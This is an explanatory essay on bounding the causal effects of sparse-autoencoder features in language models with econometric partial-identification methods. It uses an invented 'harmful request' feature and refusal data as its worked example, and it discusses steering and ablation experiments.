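# Bounds on causal claims about a neural network when the explanation keeps only a few features

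## What does it mean to say that a feature causes a model's behaviour?

Interpretability researchers explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Their explanations usually name a few features, such as one that activates when a request looks dangerous, and leave out the rest of the network's internal state. If the omitted part also influences the behaviour, the reported data may be consistent with many different values for a named feature's effect. Econometricians have studied this kind of problem since about 1990 under the name partial identification. Their methods compute the range of values consistent with the data instead of a single best estimate. Whether those methods apply to neural networks depends first on what "the effect of a feature" means.

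### Activations, features and the part left out

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long vector of numbers. Successive layers update these vectors, and the model computes probabilities for the next token from the last vector. The activation, H, is the vector that the network computes at a chosen site for a given input. The readout, F, is the computation from H to a measured behaviour, Y. Here Y is refusal, with Y = 1 if the model declines a request and Y = 0 if it complies. For Y to depend on the input only through H, all the information must pass through the chosen site. One such site is the vectors for all tokens between two layers, taken together.

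A feature is a number that researchers compute from H and give a human-readable meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which urges interpretability researchers to adopt the vocabulary of causal inference, lists four things called features: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). The dictionary sense now dominates, and the dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

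An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned features, few of which are active at once. In the form that Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give, it first computes the feature strengths

z = σ(A(H − b) + c),

where A is a matrix, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that never returns a negative number and turns many entries into exact zeros. It then rebuilds the activation as Ĥ = b + Dz. Each column of the matrix D is the direction belonging to one feature, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make ‖H − Ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. The result is an approximation. Templeton and colleagues already called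 it an "approximate decomposition" in their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, now also available as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). The gap H − Ĥ is the SAE's error term, and the network goes on using whatever information sits in it.

Even for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time. A list of 80 features for every token would be too long for a person to read, so an explanation reports only a few. The feature bottleneck is the map from the full activation to those few features. Here T is the feature whose effect is at issue, W is the other reported features, and U is the discarded remainder of the activation, which includes every active feature the explanation leaves out and the SAE's error term.

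Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, model a neural network as a deterministic causal system and point out that its low-level causal facts are already known, because an experimenter can read the weights and can measure and change every internal number exactly. Epidemiologists don't have that kind of access to what they study. But a complete list of weights and activations explains nothing to a human reader, so people compress it. A causal claim based on the compressed record has the same gaps as the record, so U is unknown to anyone who has only the explanation.

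### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes for the same unit. Peng Ding presents the standard framework in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Here the unit is a prompt, and it has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the model does if the feature T is active, and Y(0) is what it does if T is inactive. The effect for that prompt is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average causal effect is the mean of this difference over all prompts. An ordinary record contains only one of the two outcomes for each prompt, so half of the potential outcomes are always missing.

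Writing Y(1) requires two assumptions. The first is that one prompt's outcome does not depend on whether T is active on another prompt, which is safe enough when the model handles prompts separately. The second, called consistency, is that setting T to a given value has one well-defined result, no matter how we set it. Consistency is doubtful for features, because many different changes to H produce the same value of T.

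The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a second notation, which marks the same distinction with a "do". P(Y=1 | T=1) is the refusal rate among prompts on which T happens to be active. P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) is what the refusal rate would be if someone made T active on every prompt, and it equals the average of Y(1).

The two rates differ when there is a confounder, something that influences both the feature and the behaviour. Ding's example is a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a small puncture, both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%) because doctors had operated on 77% of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, and only 24% of those with small ones.

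### A thousand prompts

The same thing can happen inside a network. In an invented example, someone runs 1,000 prompts through a model and records whether T, a feature labelled "harmful request", is active and whether the model refuses. The other reported features, W, have the same values on all 1,000 prompts, so they don't affect the comparison. T is active on 300 prompts, of which the model refuses 270, and inactive on 700, of which it refuses 140. The refusal rates are 0.90 and 0.20, a raw difference of 0.70.

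Now suppose the discarded part of the activation comes down to a single yes-or-no variable U, say whether the prompt mentions a weapon. The explanation does not report it. With U restored, the (still invented) numbers are these:

| Feature T | Discarded U | Prompts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | 1 | 240 | 240 | 1.00 |
| active | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| inactive | 1 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
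| inactive | 0 | 640 | 86 | 0.13 |

Rates strictly between 0 and 1 occur because the model samples its output tokens, so F gives a probability of refusal rather than a fixed outcome.

Where U = 1, the feature makes little difference: 1.00 against 0.90, a gap of 0.10. Where U = 0 the gap is 0.50 − 0.134, or about 0.366. To get the average effect, one weights each gap by the share of all prompts it applies to, which is the adjustment formula that Ding derives:

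Σᵤ P(U=u) · [P(Y=1 | T=1, U=u) − P(Y=1 | T=0, U=u)] = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.366 ≈ 0.29.

The raw difference of 0.70 is more than twice as large. It weights the same four refusal rates wrongly, because U = 1 holds for 80% of the prompts with T active and only 9% of those with T inactive. If T had been inactive on the 300 prompts where it was active, the model would still have refused about 224 of them, a rate of 0.75, compared with 0.20 on the other 700. That difference of about 0.55 is selection bias, and only the remaining 0.15 is the effect of T on the prompts where it was active.

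Adjusting for U gives the causal effect only if, among prompts with the same U, whether T is active is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Statisticians call this condition ignorability, and the example meets it by construction. The calculation also assumes that T and U can each be set without changing the other. That is a substantial assumption when both are computed from the same activation, and it is examined later.

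### Why more prompts do not help

Someone who has only the record of T and Y sees 270 out of 300 and 140 out of 700. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference of 0.70 is about 0.045, and with a million prompts in the same proportions it would be about 0.001. These margins measure only sampling error, so they can't be used to tell whether the causal effect is 0.70 or 0.29. A second network could have the same totals but with U = 1 equally common whether or not T is active. Adjusting for U would then change nothing, and the effect would be 0.70. The two networks produce identical records of T and Y, so recording T and Y on more prompts can't distinguish them.

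The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished sampling error from failure of identification in 1949. Sampling error comes from having finitely many observations, while a failure of identification would remain even if one knew the distribution of the observations exactly. *A general theory of identification* (2020) says that statistical inference is about "how" to learn from data and identification is about "what" can be learned from it. Missing outcomes are the simplest case. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a larger survey brings in more answers but also more people who do not answer, and if nobody knows why they do not answer, the population average remains uncertain at any sample size. Better data, such as a record of U in the prompt example, would help.

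The identified set of a quantity is the set of all values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The quantity is partially identified when that set is smaller than the full logical range but larger than a point. For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing, and if the data and assumptions didn't fix a quantity exactly, they added assumptions until they did. Stronger assumptions shrink the set but give others less reason to believe the conclusion, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A claim that the feature's effect is 0.70 relies on such an assumption, usually unstated, that nothing in U matters for both T and refusal.

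### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "the effect of feature T" can refer to at least three different questions, and neither econometrics nor interpretability has a settled way to distinguish them.

When the data are observations of T, W and Y from ordinary runs, the task is to find which values of the causal effect are consistent with them. Partial identification is suited to this task. Without assumptions about U, the answer is generally a range.

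*What happens when T is set to a value, by unspecified means?* The effect of setting T to 1 rather than 0 is P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(T=0)), which is 0.29 in the invented table. But T is a summary of H, so changing T requires replacing H with another activation, and "set T to 1" does not specify which one.

*What does a specified edit to the activation do?* An edit is a vector e that an experimenter adds to the activation H, and its average effect is the mean of F(H + e) − F(H). This effect is well defined and can be measured by running the network. Geiger and colleagues had to widen the usual definition of an intervention to include such edits, because textbook interventions overwrite a variable or replace the mechanism that computes it. Features are spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so overwriting neurons cannot isolate a single feature. Adding e modifies the layer's output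 instead of replacing it.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues write their edit as H′ = H + (τ − a)d, where a is the feature's present strength, τ the intended one and d its direction in the SAE. Setting τ = 0 removes the feature, and they also tried setting it to its average and increasing it. They studied wrong answers that two Gemma 3 models gave to multiple-choice questions. Classifiers using SAE features predicted these errors fairly well, ranking a wrong case above a right one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Editing the most promising features had much less effect. Of 41,280 edits applied over the question and answer-option text, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, which could pool up to a thousand features, while each edit changed one. Even so, a feature can predict an error well even if changing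 that feature rarely corrects it.

Steering works better for refusal. He and colleagues looked for SAE features that were active on the words of a refusal, picked one in Qwen3-4B, and added a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token but the first. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, and refusals of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. This is strong evidence about the edit, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because pushing an activation a long way in almost any direction may change behaviour. In the control condition, adding the direction of a randomly chosen feature cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3%, which the team interprets as indiscriminate disruption of the model. Their score counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so garbled output would count as compliance.

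The size of the effect also depends on which conditions are compared. Steering experiments like this one compare an edited model with an untouched one, whereas the 0.29 in the invented example compares T active everywhere with T inactive everywhere. The untouched invented model refuses 410 of the 1,000 prompts. If an edit could set T without changing U, switching T on everywhere would raise the refusal rate by 0.24, from 0.41 to 0.65, and switching it off everywhere would lower the rate by only about 0.05. A researcher who ablates the feature and one who amplifies it would therefore both be right to report very different effects.

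### What each kind of evidence supports

Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The raw difference of 0.70 is evidence of this first kind, association. If replacing the activation changes the refusal rate, we can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They add that an intervention can also change how the rest of the network processes the variable, so the procedure itself may cause part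 of the measured effect.

A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example, that a particular prompt got past the model's refusals and that a certain change to the activation would have made the model refuse. Averages cannot settle such claims, even if they take U into account. Of the 60 invented prompts with T active and U = 0, the model refused 30, and we would expect it to refuse about 8 if T were inactive. We can't tell from the table whether those 8 would all be among the 30.

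Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims need a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, which ordinary patching experiments do not supply. This seems too strict for a fully specified edit, because one can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws, apply the edit and observe the output directly. But the rerun shows the effect of the edit, which can be attributed to the feature only if the edit changed that feature and nothing else that affects the output.

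Researchers often use stronger causal language than their methods support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of the causal ladder that the method reached with the rung that the wording implied. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, typically because of verbs like "encodes" or a phrase like "the circuit". The count depends on how one maps verbs to rungs, and the team grants that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field, so it measures ambiguity at least as much as error.

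## What can be concluded when nothing is assumed about the discarded information?

A record of ordinary runs lacks half of the potential outcomes, so treating the raw difference of 0.70 in the invented example as the average effect requires an assumption about the missing half. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989; journal version 1990) bounds the average effect without that assumption. It calculates how low and how high the effect could be if the missing outcomes were as unfavourable or as favourable as possible, using only the record and the known limits of the outcome.

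### The derivation

Take the average of Y(1), which is the refusal rate if T were active on every prompt. It is a weighted average over the prompts where T was in fact active and those where it was not:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | T=1] · P(T=1) + E[Y(1) | T=0] · P(T=0).

Where T was active, Y(1) is what the model did, so the first term is 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27. The second term is 0.7 times the refusal rate that the other 700 prompts would have had with T active. Nobody observed that rate, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the whole expression lies between 0.27 and 0.27 + 0.7 = 0.97. We can bound the average of Y(0) the same way, except that the unknown is the refusal rate that the 300 active prompts would have had with T inactive.

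| Refusal rate | Observed part | Missing share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T active everywhere | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| T inactive everywhere | 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The effect is smallest when the first rate is at its lowest and the second is at its highest, which gives 0.27 − 0.44 = −0.17. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 0.97 − 0.14 = 0.83. The range [−0.17, 0.83] contains both the 0.29 calculated from the full invented table and the raw value of 0.70. For an outcome on another scale, its lowest and highest possible values replace 0 and 1.

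The bounds usually called "no-assumption bounds" still assume consistency and that one prompt does not affect another, because Y(1) is not well defined without these assumptions. They place no restriction on what the discarded information is or how it relates to T and to refusal.

Manski came to the method from surveys, where he had asked what share of homeless people would have a home six months later when interviewers could find only some of them again. A causal question has the same form, because the outcome under the other treatment is missing. James Robins derived related bounds in 1989 for trials in which patients depart from their assigned treatment, and Imbens (2014) credits both him and Manski in *Instrumental Variables*. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran had tried filling in missing survey answers with worst-case values, but he later judged the resulting bounds too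 wide to be useful.

### The same bounds as joint probabilities

Computer scientists usually write the bounds in another form. With x for the state of the feature, y for the outcome of interest and y′ for its absence,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′).

Here P(x, y) is the share of all prompts on which x and y occurred together. T was already active on 300 of the 1,000 prompts, so making it active changes nothing there, and the model still refuses on 270 and complies on 30. On the other 700, the model could either refuse or comply. So the refusal rate with T active on every prompt is at least 0.27 and at most 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, as before.

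*Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) calls bounds of this form Tian-Pearl bounds. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first appeared in 2000), Tian and Pearl bounded a harder quantity, the probability that one event was a necessary or sufficient cause of another, without knowing the process that generated the data.

The discarded U in the invented example is a single yes-or-no variable, but in a real network U may have thousands of dimensions. *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* (Ilse, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that one hidden variable with as many values as the treatment can replace any number of hidden confounders, without changing the observed distribution or the result of setting the treatment. The replacement is a copy of the value that the treatment takes when nobody intervenes. A two-valued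 hidden variable is therefore general enough for a feature that is on or off. The probability of y when the feature is set to x is the sum of P(x, y), which comes from the cases already at x, and a remainder from the other cases. That remainder is between 0 and 1 − P(x), which gives the bounds.

### Why the data cannot narrow the range further

Bounds are sharp if the data and assumptions are compatible with every value between them. In the example, the effect is −0.17 if all 700 prompts with T inactive would have led to compliance had T been active, and all 300 with T active would have led to refusal had it been inactive. Both suppositions can hold at once because they concern different prompts. Such a network would be odd, but it would produce the same record of T and Y that we have. Swapping refusal and compliance in these suppositions gives 0.83, and swapping them for only some of the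 prompts gives the values in between.

Bounds that are sharp individually are not always sharp together. Francesca Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives an example with an outcome between 0 and 3 that researchers observe for two-thirds of a population. They can calculate a sharp bound on the share of people below each threshold, but a cumulative distribution can satisfy all of these bounds and still be impossible. Molinari draws one that puts only one-ninth of the population between 1 and 2, although the observed cases alone put two-ninths there. Someone who measured graded harmfulness instead of refusal, and wanted the whole distribution of scores, would have to check for this problem.

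### Why the range always contains zero

A record of ordinary runs cannot rule out a zero effect without an added assumption. If the feature has no effect, each prompt's missing outcome equals its observed one, and any record is consistent with this.

The bounds on the average effect are exactly as wide as the outcome's possible range, because each prompt has exactly one missing outcome, which could lie anywhere in that range. For refusal, the width is 1. Without any data, we would know only that the effect lies between −1 and 1, a width of 2, so the record always halves the width.

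For a yes-or-no outcome the endpoints have a simple reading. Rearranging the formulas gives

largest effect = P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0, Y=0) = 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83,

smallest effect = −[P(T=1, Y=0) + P(T=0, Y=1)] = −(0.03 + 0.14) = −0.17.

The upper endpoint is the accuracy of T as a predictor of refusal, which is the share of prompts on which the feature and refusal agree. Better prediction moves the range up without shortening it. A feature that predicted refusal perfectly would have the range [0, 1], which still includes zero effect, because something in U that always accompanies T could be causing all the refusals.

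The result about width holds for a feature with two states, but SAE features have graded strengths. If T has several levels and the question compares two of them, prompts at any other level have both outcomes missing. Molinari gives the width as the outcome's range times (2 − the combined share of prompts at the two levels). If T were off on 700 prompts, weak on 200 and strong on 100, the comparison of strong with off would have width 2 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.2. With finely graded strengths, hardly any prompts have a given exact strength, so the width may approach 2 when two such strengths are compared. Treating a feature as on or off avoids this, but "on" then covers many different strengths, which makes consistency harder to defend.

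### Why reporting more features does not help by itself

A natural response is to report more of the activation. Suppose an explanation adds features to W, so that we can sort the prompts into groups with the same W and compute a range for each group. By the formulas above, the range in the group W = w runs from −P(Y≠T | W=w) to P(Y=T | W=w). To get the overall range, weight each group by its share of the prompts:

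Σ_w P(W=w) · P(Y=T | W=w) = P(Y=T).

This equals the upper endpoint without W, and the same calculation gives the earlier lower endpoint. The averages are also sharp, because the missing outcomes in one group don't constrain those in another, so all groups could be at their lower endpoints together. Each group's range has width 1 and contains zero, so W does not determine the sign of the effect even for a subset of the prompts.

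The argument holds even if the added feature is the confounder. Suppose someone reports U, the weapon variable from the invented table. Among the 300 prompts with U = 1, feature and refusal agree on 246, which gives bounds of [−0.18, 0.82]. Among the other 700 they agree on 584, which gives about [−0.166, 0.834]. Weighted by 0.3 and 0.7, these average to [−0.17, 0.83], the same range as without U. Reporting U can't narrow the range while another confounder might remain. If we assume that none does, the same information reduces the range to the single value 0.29.

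Lee and Weidner (2026), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, explain the difference by whether one observation is informative about another. Manski's bounds use each observation alone. If ignorability holds within a group, a treated case is informative about what would have happened to an untreated one, and even pairs of observations with the same W can narrow the range. With enough treated and untreated observations in every group, the range shrinks to a single number. Keeping more features can make ignorability more believable, but fewer prompts then share the same values, so it is harder to get enough observations of both kinds in each group.

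### Outcomes with no limits

Interpretability experiments often measure a logit instead of a refusal. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a token before converting the scores into probabilities, and by definition it has no upper or lower limit. The lowest and highest possible values in Manski's formula are therefore minus and plus infinity, and the range for the effect also runs from minus to plus infinity. Collecting cases from both states does not help, because even if only one logit in a million is missing, its unknown value could move the average to any number.

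The network's architecture may limit the range. Many language models rescale the last vector to a standard size before computing logits, so one can calculate the largest possible logit from the weights. The range is then finite but still very wide, because this maximum is usually well above any logit the model produces in practice.

Medians and other quantiles are less sensitive to extreme values than means, and Molinari shows that they can have finite bounds even when the outcome has no limits. In the example, the median logit with T inactive everywhere must lie between roughly the 29th and the 71st percentile of the logits on the 700 inactive prompts. But the change in a quantile still has no finite bound in either direction. A finite bound would require T to be active often enough to bound the quantile with T active everywhere and rarely enough to bound the same quantile with T inactive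 everywhere, and these requirements contradict each other.

Measuring the outcome as a probability instead of a logit brings the width of the range back to 1, but the range is then for the effect on the probability. With all other logits fixed, raising a token's logit by one takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.01 to only 0.027. A range for the average effect on the probability therefore does not determine a range for the average effect on the logit. Researchers who choose the probability because it is bounded should also be interested in effects on probability.

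### Are such wide ranges useless?

In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding calls the bounds uninformative and often uninteresting in practice because they so often contain zero. They don't show whether the feature promotes or prevents refusal, but they can refute claims about the size of its effect. A feature that agreed with refusal on 30% of prompts could not raise the refusal rate by more than 0.30 on average, whatever the explanation had discarded.

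The bounds are also tighter for some comparisons than for others. Removing a feature changes something only where the feature was active, so when we compare the untouched model with the model with T inactive everywhere, the width of the bounds is the share of prompts on which T is active. In the example, the untouched model refuses 41% of prompts and the model with T inactive everywhere refuses between 14% and 44%, so the change lies between −0.27 and 0.03. If a rarer feature were active on only 10 of the 1,000 prompts, and the model refused all 10, switching it off could lower the overall refusal rate by at most 0.01, even if we knew nothing about U. Switching it on everywhere could produce any refusal rate from 0.01 to 1. Many SAE features are rare, so an explanation may put a firm upper limit on how much ablation changes an average but support almost no conclusions about amplification.

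For the on-versus-off effect itself, the range is mainly useful as a starting point. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds, so readers can see where a conclusion comes from. In the prompt example, the positive sign comes entirely from assumptions about U. A researcher may well have good reasons for those assumptions, but the reasons concern U and don't come from counting refusals. Manski adds that people who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide range. He blames "the lure of incredible certitude" for the habit of reporting exact numbers anyway. He says journals and the public reward definite findings, which tempts researchers to assume more than they can defend.

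Imbens accepts Manski's approach as "principled and coherent" but objects to reporting the bounds alone. In his example, randomly sent letters prompted some physicians to vaccinate their patients against flu. Under the assumptions he considers, the average effect of vaccination on hospitalisation lies between −0.24 and 0.64. For the roughly 12% of patients whose vaccination depended on the letter, the estimated effect is −0.125, with a standard error of 0.090. Imbens would report both the bounds and this estimate, because another experiment could have the same bounds with much stronger evidence about that subgroup, or none, and a reader who saw only the bounds could not tell.

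The criticism applies to features as well. A model might refuse all 1,000 prompts while T is active on 830 of them. The feature then has no association with refusal, yet the two agree on 83% of prompts, so the range is again [−0.17, 0.83]. Without assumptions, the two records are equally informative about the average effect, so the bounds are correct. But almost any added assumption would lead to different conclusions from the two records, so the refusal rates of 0.90 and 0.20 and the number of prompts behind each belong next to the range.

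### Choosing when the sign is unknown

Manski answers the charge of uselessness with decision theory. A person can act without first accepting one value in the range as true. Suppose an operator faces a stream of harmful requests like the 1,000 prompts and wants as many refusals as possible. The operator can hold T active or inactive on each request, and makes it active on a fraction z of them. Regret is the shortfall in refusals compared with the best choice the operator could have made if the effect were known. The minimax-regret rule picks the z whose worst possible regret is smallest.

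Write L = −0.17 and U = 0.83 for the endpoints (in this calculation U is a number, not the discarded information). If the effect is positive, T should have been active everywhere, and the loss is at most (1 − z)U. If it is negative, T should have been inactive everywhere, and the loss is at most −zL. Raising z lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

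(1 − z)U = −zL, which gives z = U/(U − L) = 0.83/(0.83 + 0.17) = 0.83.

The operator would make T active on a random 83% of requests, with a worst-case loss of 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.14 refusals per request. The worst-case loss is 0.17 if T is active on all requests and 0.83 if it is active on none. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms often forbid treating like cases differently. The rule then picks the option that would have been assigned to more than half of the requests, here T active throughout, which raises the worst-case loss slightly, to 0.17. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) adds that without this constraint, the rule treats all cases alike only if one option is at least as good as the other under every possible value of the missing data. With no-assumption bounds on a yes-or-no outcome, that happens only if the feature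 and the behaviour agree on every prompt or disagree on every prompt.

This shows how someone can act sensibly on a range that contains zero. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to explain the model, because the 0.83 balances two possible mistakes and is not evidence that T causes refusal. That figure also depends on considering only the worst cases. An operator who thought every effect in the range equally likely would expect a gain of 0.33 and make T active on every request.

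Sampling error complicates the choice further. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Jörg Stoye for experiments whose findings may not carry over to the population of interest. If that doubt is small relative to the sampling error, the minimax-regret rule follows the sign of the estimate. With more doubt it randomises, and with enough doubt it splits cases evenly and does not depend on the data. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) penalises the square of regret instead, and its rule divides the cases no matter how narrow the range is. In the prompt example, where we take the proportions as exact, squaring makes no difference because the two worst-case losses are still equal at z = 0.83.

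## Which assumptions narrow the range, and do neural networks satisfy them?

The no-assumption range of [−0.17, 0.83] allows for some very odd networks. Economists exclude such cases with assumptions that limit what the missing outcomes could be without specifying their exact values. They may assume that a treatment never lowers anyone's outcome, that people who received it would have had higher outcomes than others even without it, or that some random event changed who received it and affected the outcome in no other way. Economists justify these assumptions with what they know about people and institutions, while researchers studying a network have to justify them with what they know about activations.

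### Monotone response

Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, worked out what follows if an outcome never falls when the treatment increases. For a feature that is on or off, the assumption is

Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every prompt.

It concerns how prompts respond to T and leaves open which prompts activate T. On the 300 prompts with T active we know Y(1), and Y(0) can't exceed it. On the other 700 we know Y(0), and Y(1) can't fall below it. The refusal rate with T active everywhere must therefore be at least the ordinary rate of 0.41, and the rate with T inactive everywhere at most 0.41:

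0.41 ≤ E[Y(1)] ≤ 0.97 and 0.14 ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ 0.41.

The effect then lies in [0, 0.83]. The new lower limit comes entirely from the assumption, because if no prompt has a negative effect, the average can't be negative either. If we assumed instead that T never raises refusal, the same data would give [−0.17, 0].

A few exceptions widen the range only slightly. If T lowers refusal on at most 5% of prompts, the average effect can't be below −0.05, and the range becomes [−0.05, 0.83]. So for a network, we need to know how often a feature works in the opposite direction, not just whether it ever does.

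### Features that push in opposite directions

Steering experiments have found such reversals. *Contrastive activation addition* averages the differences between activations on paired examples of a behaviour and its opposite, then adds the result to new activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that some inputs are "anti-steerable", meaning that the added vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour. These inputs are rarer when the averaged differences point in similar directions. Each one violates monotone response for that edit, even if the edit works on average.

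Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. In each context where a feature was active, they ran the rest of the network from the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, then again with that feature set to zero in the reconstruction, and compared the logits of all tokens. Across three SAEs, 10,632 features related to which country a city is in had enough usable contexts. Only 25 of them changed the logits in nearly the same direction each time. Another 14 moved the logits along a single line, but in opposite directions in different contexts.

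Those 14 are the clearest evidence against monotone response, because an outcome that rises along the line in one context falls in another. The shortage of consistent directions is weaker evidence, because the team compared changes across the whole vocabulary. A feature could raise the probability of refusal in every context while its effects on thousands of other tokens varied.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) separates these two kinds of inconsistency with two scores, for 300 features in each of four models. Both scores measure how closely the logit changes in individual contexts align with the average change. Opposite changes lower the first score but not the second, which depends only on whether the changes lie along one line. Duan adds a fixed amount of the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature to a fixed value, because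 clamping weakens the feature where it was strong and strengthens it where it was weak, so even a feature with a perfectly monotone response would appear to reverse.

Whether a response is monotone also depends on which outcome is measured. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that kept the task fixed but remapped the answer labels. Unedited models followed the new mapping, but the steering effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. Such an edit may always make one label more likely, yet make a correct answer more likely under one mapping and less likely under another. These steering vectors were much larger than the models' natural activation changes, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary use. Hoang and colleagues' removals are closer to ordinary use because they only take a feature from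 its natural strength to zero.

### Reversals at greater strength

An effect can also reverse on a single input as steering gets stronger. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived this in a simplified language model. Their steering vector is the average activation on contexts that express a concept minus the average on contexts that do not, and α is the multiple of it that they add. Let p_z be the ordinary probability of token z in some context. Let M_z be the mean log probability of z in the concept's contexts minus its mean log probability in the other contexts. In their model, steering changes the probability of z to

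p_z(α) = p_z exp(αM_z) / Σ_k p_k exp(αM_k).

The logarithm of this probability changes with α at a rate equal to M_z minus the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises with α. Once the average passes M_z, token z starts to lose probability, so only the tokens with the highest M gain throughout.

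In an invented example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 without steering, and M values of 0, 1 and 2. As the steering strength α increases, the middle token's probability rises from 0.09 to a peak of 0.32 at α ≈ 2.25, then falls to 0.06 at α = 5, below its starting value. The peak depends on the probabilities without steering, which differ between contexts, so the same strength can raise a token's probability on one prompt and lower it on another.

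The simplified model assumes perfect training and assigns every token to exactly one concept, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed its predictions in experiments on eleven language models. In their theory, the combined probability of all the target concept's tokens keeps rising with α, so a broader outcome could still respond monotonically. The count of one stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry", could therefore fall while refusals overall became more likely. Assuming a limit on how fast refusal can change with strength, rather than a single direction of change, would allow for reversals.

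### Monotone selection

Economists often disagree about whether a proposed source of random variation is valid. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, responded with weaker assumptions, including monotone treatment selection. In their application, it means that people who got more schooling would on average have earned at least as much as others at any given level of schooling. For the feature T, it means

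E[Y(t) | T=1] ≥ E[Y(t) | T=0], for t = 0 and t = 1.

The assumption is that if we held T in the same state on every prompt, the model would refuse the 300 prompts that normally activate T at least as often as the other 700. With T active, the model refuses 90% of the 300, so it would refuse at most 90% of the 700. With T inactive, it refuses 20% of the 700, so it would refuse at least 20% of the 300. E[Y(1)] is therefore at most 0.90, and E[Y(0)] is at least 0.20. The lower limit on E[Y(1)] stays at 0.27 and the upper limit on E[Y(0)] stays at 0.44, so the effect lies in [−0.17, 0.70].

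Under monotone selection, a researcher can report the raw difference, 0.70, only as the most the effect could be. The invented table with U restored meets this assumption. With T inactive everywhere, the model would refuse 0.75 of the 300 prompts and 0.20 of the 700. With T active everywhere, it would refuse 0.90 of the 300 and about 0.54 of the 700. The 300 prompts have the higher refusal rate in both cases, as the assumption requires.

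Real networks may often meet this assumption too. Imbens traces the economists' approach to situations in which people choose their treatment, so those who receive it already differ from those who don't. Similarly, a network computes T from the same activation that contains U. If training has produced several features that respond to danger, they will tend to be active together and push the output toward the same answer.

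Hoang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and removed them together. On a word-sorting task, removing nine features of one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Features that are active together can therefore support the same answer. But the selected features were active on nearly every example, so the experiment does not compare prompts that activate a feature with prompts that don't.

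Selection can also run the other way, as in the kidney-stone study, where surgeons operated mostly on the harder cases. Similarly, in a collection of jailbreaks, a "harmful request" feature might be most active on the most dangerous requests, and attackers might have given those the most persuasive pretexts, so that the rest of the activation pushed the model towards compliance. Monotone selection is thus an assumption about both the feature and the set of prompts, so justifying it for everyday requests does not justify it for attacks.

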